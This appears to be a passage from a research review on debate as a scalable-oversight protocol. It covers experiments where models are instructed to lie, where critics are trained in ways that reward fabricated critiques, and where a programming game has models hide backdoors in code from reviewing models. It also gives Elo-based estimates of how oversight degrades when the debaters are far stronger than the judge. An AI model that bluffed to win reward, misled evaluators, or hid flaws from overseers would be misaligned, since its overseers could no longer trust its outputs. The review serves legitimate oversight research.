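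Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work for ideal players may not be learnable by this kind of training. They regard the problem as structural and not just a result of using small models, but they do not present it as a refutation of the theory. Their evidence for a structural problem is thin, because they kept the debates shallow to save computing power and they interpret the sample debate as showing that the task needs more advanced models. In their summary, they also describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

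For the question of lying, the main limitation is that no persuader became skilled enough to test the protocol. In theory, the protocol protects against obfuscated arguments, but Guan and Hou's models never produced any on purpose. As Guan and Hou propose, a useful test would start with an estimator whose probabilities are already reliable and a prover that can split a claim sensibly.

### Why fabricated critiques pay

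In the mathematics experiments, training with a critic suppressed many of the tricks that made fallacious solutions convincing, but it also rewarded fabricated critiques. This is largely because the proposer can always try to win with a correct answer, while the critic can win honestly only when the proposer has made a mistake, which happens less often as the proposer improves.

When about 75% of answers are correct, a critic that rarely concedes must be attacking correct answers most of the time. Some of those attacks will identify real gaps in the reasoning, but none can truthfully show that the answer is wrong. Attacking can still increase the critic's reward, because winning over one vote in eight adds 0.125, while conceding adds nothing.

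This differs from the game that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, in which both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. The critics' bluffing therefore tests whether a correct answer can withstand an opponent practised at lying, not whether lying beats honesty when a debater can choose its side. Correct answers usually withstood the bluffing when there was a word limit and the judge could check the mathematics, but often did not when the judge was weak or words were unlimited.

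Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the critic, which they compare to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. In their view, false objections are tolerable as long as correct solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. But one model learned both roles, so the model that users would receive has also practised bluffing. They leave to future research whether that practice makes it more deceptive in other settings.

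One alternative is to let the critic agree without losing. Kenton and colleagues tried this by allowing draws, but in preliminary runs it worked no better than training without a critic. Rewarding the critic for accurate verdicts would remove the incentive to bluff, but it requires knowing the correct answers, and debate is meant for problems whose answers nobody knows.

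## What changes when the persuader is stronger or weaker than the defender?

When two copies of one model debate, neither side can win by being more capable. Real persuaders and defenders may not be evenly matched, because developers could use different models for the two roles or train one model more than the other.

Two capability gaps matter here, one between the persuader and the defender and another between the debaters and the judge. In the sweets problem, a strong persuader might make a case for 8 that a weak defender cannot answer. If both debaters are strong, they can be evenly matched and still argue in terms that the judge cannot follow. Making them equally stronger widens their gap to the judge without creating one between them.

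### How many points is the truth worth?

Elo ratings can put the advantage of being right and a gap in capability on the same scale. If being right is worth t points to the defender and the persuader is g points stronger, the defender wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−(t − g)/400)).

Suppose the correct side wins 60% of debates between equally strong opponents. Since g is zero in those debates, the truth advantage t is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. Against a persuader 200 points stronger, the defender is a net 130 points behind and wins about 32% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for larger truth advantages.

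| Correct side's win rate between equals | Points the truth is worth | Win rate if the persuader is 200 points stronger | Win rate if the persuader is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 32% | 13% |
| 70% | 147 | 42% | 19% |
| 90% | 382 | 74% | 47% |

These figures assume that being right is worth the same number of points however skilled the debaters are, but Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of being right grew with the debaters' persuasiveness in debates about hidden texts. The formula also gives each model a single level of skill, although a model may be good at lying and bad at refuting, and assumes that the judge and the problems stay the same. Whether a gap of 200 points is realistic depends on how much more persuasive a model becomes as its general ability grows.

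### Does a more capable model persuade better?

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk each other out of correct answers to MMLU exam questions. They used seven models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for ten versions in all. They ranked these by mathematical ability and paired them as persuaders and defenders. The persuader had to assume that a given wrong answer was true and argue for it. The defender, which had answered correctly on its own, read the argument and replied with only the letter of its answer.

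Weaker defenders were persuaded more often, whichever model was the persuader. The persuader's rank mattered much less. For example, the small model Llama 3 8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, on 8.2% of questions, while Qwen3-32B persuaded the small model Hunyuan-7B, with its reasoning turned off, on 54.2%.

Turning on reasoning in the defender lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its reasoning. Part of this drop may come from the single-letter format, which gave defenders without a reasoning mode no room to check anything. Asking such models to think step by step made them only slightly more resistant.

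If these results carried over to debates, a large gap in general ability might produce only a small g. But Zhao and colleagues limit their finding to simple questions, which could hide a persuader's strength. A defender will keep an answer it knows well against almost any argument, and may give up one it barely knows after almost any argument, so there are few questions on which a better argument could change the result. The persuader also had to argue for whichever wrong answer was listed as option D, so a strong model could not pick the most tempting one.

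Strong models may also have weakened their own arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 8.7 points less persuasive with its reasoning mode on than with it off, even though the defender could not see the reasoning. The researchers suspect that reasoning led persuaders to include material that conflicted with their assigned answer. GPT-4 similarly revealed that it was arguing for a false answer in the debates about abstract algebra.

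Training could remove that handicap without making a model better at mathematics. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 1,700 successful attempts by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 to persuade others of everyday proposals, such as taking up vertical farming. With one of the strategies tested, the small model's average success rate rose from 51% to 95%, close to DeepSeek's 98%. A persuader's rating in debates can therefore be much higher than its general ability suggests.

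### Padding that persuades

Showing the defender the persuader's reasoning increased persuasion success by about 21 points on average. To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text in one pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The replacements included padding and a repeated conclusion, each exactly as long as the original reasoning.

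| Text sent along with the argument | Defender adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The persuader's reasoning added 19.5 points and meaningless padding added 16, so most of the gain for this defender did not require a convincing fallacy. Longer padding also worked better. The rate was 47.0% with 20 tokens, hardly above the rate with no extra text, and 67.8% with 1,000 tokens.

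Restating the conclusion had its own effect. When the researchers put one sentence stating the conclusion in a block of padding, keeping the total length the same, the rate was about 73%, and ten copies of the sentence did no better than one.

The content still mattered somewhat, since the persuader succeeded less often with Gemini's reasoning than with none. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini may have been reasoning towards the correct answer, in which case the defender was reading a rebuttal of the persuader's argument.

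These results make it harder to blame fallacies when a defender gives up a correct answer. The persuader's argument might explain the 46.3%, but so might the bare claim that D was right, since the test did not separate the two. If random tokens can help persuade a model, that model is a poor test of whether a false argument is hard to refute. Padding also takes no skill to produce, which may be another reason the persuader's ability mattered so little.

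Length, at least, is easy to control. Kenton and colleagues removed the length advantage from their critic by setting a word limit on critiques. Zhao and colleagues made several defender models more resistant to persuasion by prompting them to identify misleading statements in the message before answering, but warn that such a prompt can also stop a model from accepting a valid correction.

### Unequal models on mathematics problems

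No published experiment seems to vary the persuader and the defender independently in mathematics debates before a judge. The nearest substitute is *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of three models without a judge. Each model solved a problem, read the other two solutions and answered again, for four rounds. Two were copies of the same model and served as defenders. The third, the persuader, had the correct answer and instructions to argue for a plausible wrong one.

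Models sometimes drop a correct answer without any persuader, so the researchers also ran groups of three honest copies. The table shows how often four defenders lost a correct answer in the first exchange. All runs used 262 of the harder problems from the MATH collection, and the persuader was always gpt-oss-120B, which solved about 80% of them.

| Defender | Problems solved alone | Correct answers lost, no persuader | Correct answers lost, with persuader |
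|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 8.8% | 30.9% |

The persuader had little effect on the two defenders closest to it in ability and a large effect on the weakest one. Across nine pairs of models, including some tested on GSM8K, defenders tended to give in more often when the persuader's lead in accuracy was larger (r = 0.78).

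However, this pattern depends mostly on Llama models. In the six pairs where the persuader was better at mathematics, it raised the defenders' losses by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Three of those defenders were Llama models, and without them the average is about 1.1 points. When the persuader was weaker at mathematics, the average was 0.4 points.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist persuasion. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.9% of the GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 87.1%. With Qwen as the persuader, Llama lost 25.2% of its correct answers, compared with 0.7% when there was no persuader. When they switched roles, Qwen lost less than 1%. The five-point gap in accuracy doesn't convincingly explain this difference. Llama models also gave in unusually often in Kim and Khashabi's tests and in Nikeghbal's, so their training probably makes them more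 compliant. Some of the 70B model's losses may also be formatting failures, because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

Nilayam and colleagues tested one defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against both Gemma 3 12B, which solved 67.8% of the problems, and the stronger gpt-oss-120B. In the first exchange, Qwen lost 2.6% of its correct answers with Gemma and 6.0% with gpt-oss. By the last round, Gemma had the larger effect. Compared with honest copies of Qwen, the defenders' accuracy was about 8 points lower with Gemma and 6 points lower with gpt-oss, even though Gemma kept to its wrong answer throughout in only 69% of cases. The two persuaders also differ in style, so it is unclear how much of either result comes from ability.

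In the same experiment, when gpt-oss was honest and had the right answer, defenders that had started with a wrong one became correct 60–83% of the time. When it lied to defenders that had started with the right answer, it misled them 2–31% of the time. True arguments therefore succeeded more often than false ones, even though gpt-oss was better at mathematics than the defenders. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because a model is likely to be less confident in its wrong answers, which tend to be on harder problems.

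A persuader can do harm without being stronger than the defender, as ChatGPT's debates with a copy of itself had suggested in 2023. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) told one of three copies of the same model to lie. Among the problems that all the honest copies had solved at first, they measured the share on which at least one of those copies was wrong by the end. For Llama 3.1 70B, telling one copy to lie raised this share from 13.6% to 30.8% on the MATH problems. For GPT-4.1, the share hardly changed on MATH (8.7% to 9.1%) but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science problems.

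A more capable honest participant seemed to protect the weaker defender. When gpt-oss-120B replaced one of the two honest Llama copies, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. That comparison overstates the benefit of the replacement, because it counts only problems that gpt-oss had also solved at the start, and because gpt-oss was one of the two honest participants.

Being outnumbered can also hurt a stronger defender. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated whether answers were correct. Qwen3-4B was 87.8% accurate alone, while a panel that combined it with two weaker models was 84.5% accurate. Some of the drop in accuracy came from weaker models talking a stronger one out of a correct verdict.

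None of these experiments tested carefully built fallacies. In the groups with adversarial copies, the researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering the correct ones, and told the persuader to give brief reasoning without checking or hedging. They describe these errors as transparently checkable. A strong persuader had little chance to use its strength, so the small effects on GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models may not hold against a persuader that plans its deception.

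### Hidden faults in programs

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* did vary both sides independently, pairing models of widely different general ability in a game that required more planning from the deceiver. One model altered a correct solution to a competitive programming problem so that it still passed the tests but failed on an input of the model's choosing. Another model then read the program and decided whether it contained such a backdoor.

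More capable models won more often as the deceiver because they more often produced a working backdoor. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker models. Even the strongest deceivers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest readers. The reader's ability made relatively little difference.

In this game, building the false solution was the harder part, and extra ability helped more with building it than with hiding its flaw. That supports the idea that lies are harder to make than to catch. But every program the readers saw contained a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how often they would have rejected programs without one. The researchers also note that many of the backdoors were obvious to people.

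### When the debaters are stronger than the judge

The same paper's debates on TruthfulQA showed a gap of the other kind. More capable models judged better but did not debate better. In each debate, one model argued both sides of a question over three rounds, and another model judged. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a debater, based on how often judges chose the false side, and another as a judge. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

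A stronger debater model is both a stronger persuader and a stronger defender, so the improvements can cancel out and leave the debaters' ratings flat even if stronger models are more persuasive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls this result expected. If lying had improved faster than refuting, the stronger debaters would have fooled the same judge more often, and their rating would have risen. If refuting had improved faster, as Khan and colleagues' results with hidden texts would lead us to expect, their rating would have fallen. The flat ratings suggest that the two improved at about the same rate, although with only 20 questions in each set, a modest difference would be easy to miss.

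The researchers used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability. They allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, which implies that a judge this far behind would learn almost nothing from the debate, since tossing a coin gives the right answer 50% of the time. The estimates for the other three games they studied, including the backdoor game, were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

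It is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so no debate in the experiment had a gap of 400. None of the question sets was about mathematics, though one consisted of the PrOntoQA logic problems. Persuader and defender were always the same model, so the 51.7% cannot be compared with the 13% in the Elo example, where the persuader and defender are 400 points apart.

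### How the judge changes the persuader's advantage

The two gaps also affect each other, because a persuader's greater skill matters only if the judge responds to it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with legal cases. They chose 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, had four models write arguments for both sides, and presented pairs of opposing arguments to 20 versions of judge models. Each of the four advocates argued a randomly chosen side, so if one won more than half of its cases, its arguments must have been the reason.

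Stronger advocates won more often with every judge, but the margin varied widely. In the most uneven match-up, the stronger advocate won about 63% of the time when GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge and over 90% when DeepSeek's chat model was. The difference in advocacy was about 90 Elo points with the first judge and about 390 with the second, so g depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

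Other tests suggest that GPT-5-nano could not tell which argument was better, even though it looks like the more independent judge. It changed its decision 82% of the time after reading a single argument against it, compared with 7–11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swapping the order of the same two arguments reversed 58% of GPT-5-nano's verdicts and 11% of Gemini's. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the stronger of two competing arguments can persuade a judge only if the judge is able to evaluate both. A judge without that ability can be very easy to persuade with one argument and still show little preference between two.

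*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) provides related evidence from logic puzzles. When the majority of a group of models started out wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved to the correct answer in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. The paper attributes the difference to weaker models' inability to assess the quality of opinions.

The legal cases had no agreed answers, so the study cannot show whether the stronger advocates' victories were mistakes. In a mathematics debate, such victories could be mistakes. A judge that is good at recognising the better-argued case helps the defender only if the correct argument is also the better-argued one, and a much stronger persuader may be able to make the false argument better. A judge that cannot compare the arguments gives a verdict that is close to random, which protects the defender from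 the persuader's skill but also removes the benefit of being right.

For debate to help, the judge has to be weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. In Elasky and colleagues' work, critics helped only judges that were clearly worse than the critics at spotting errors, but Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was fooled by even simple bluffs.
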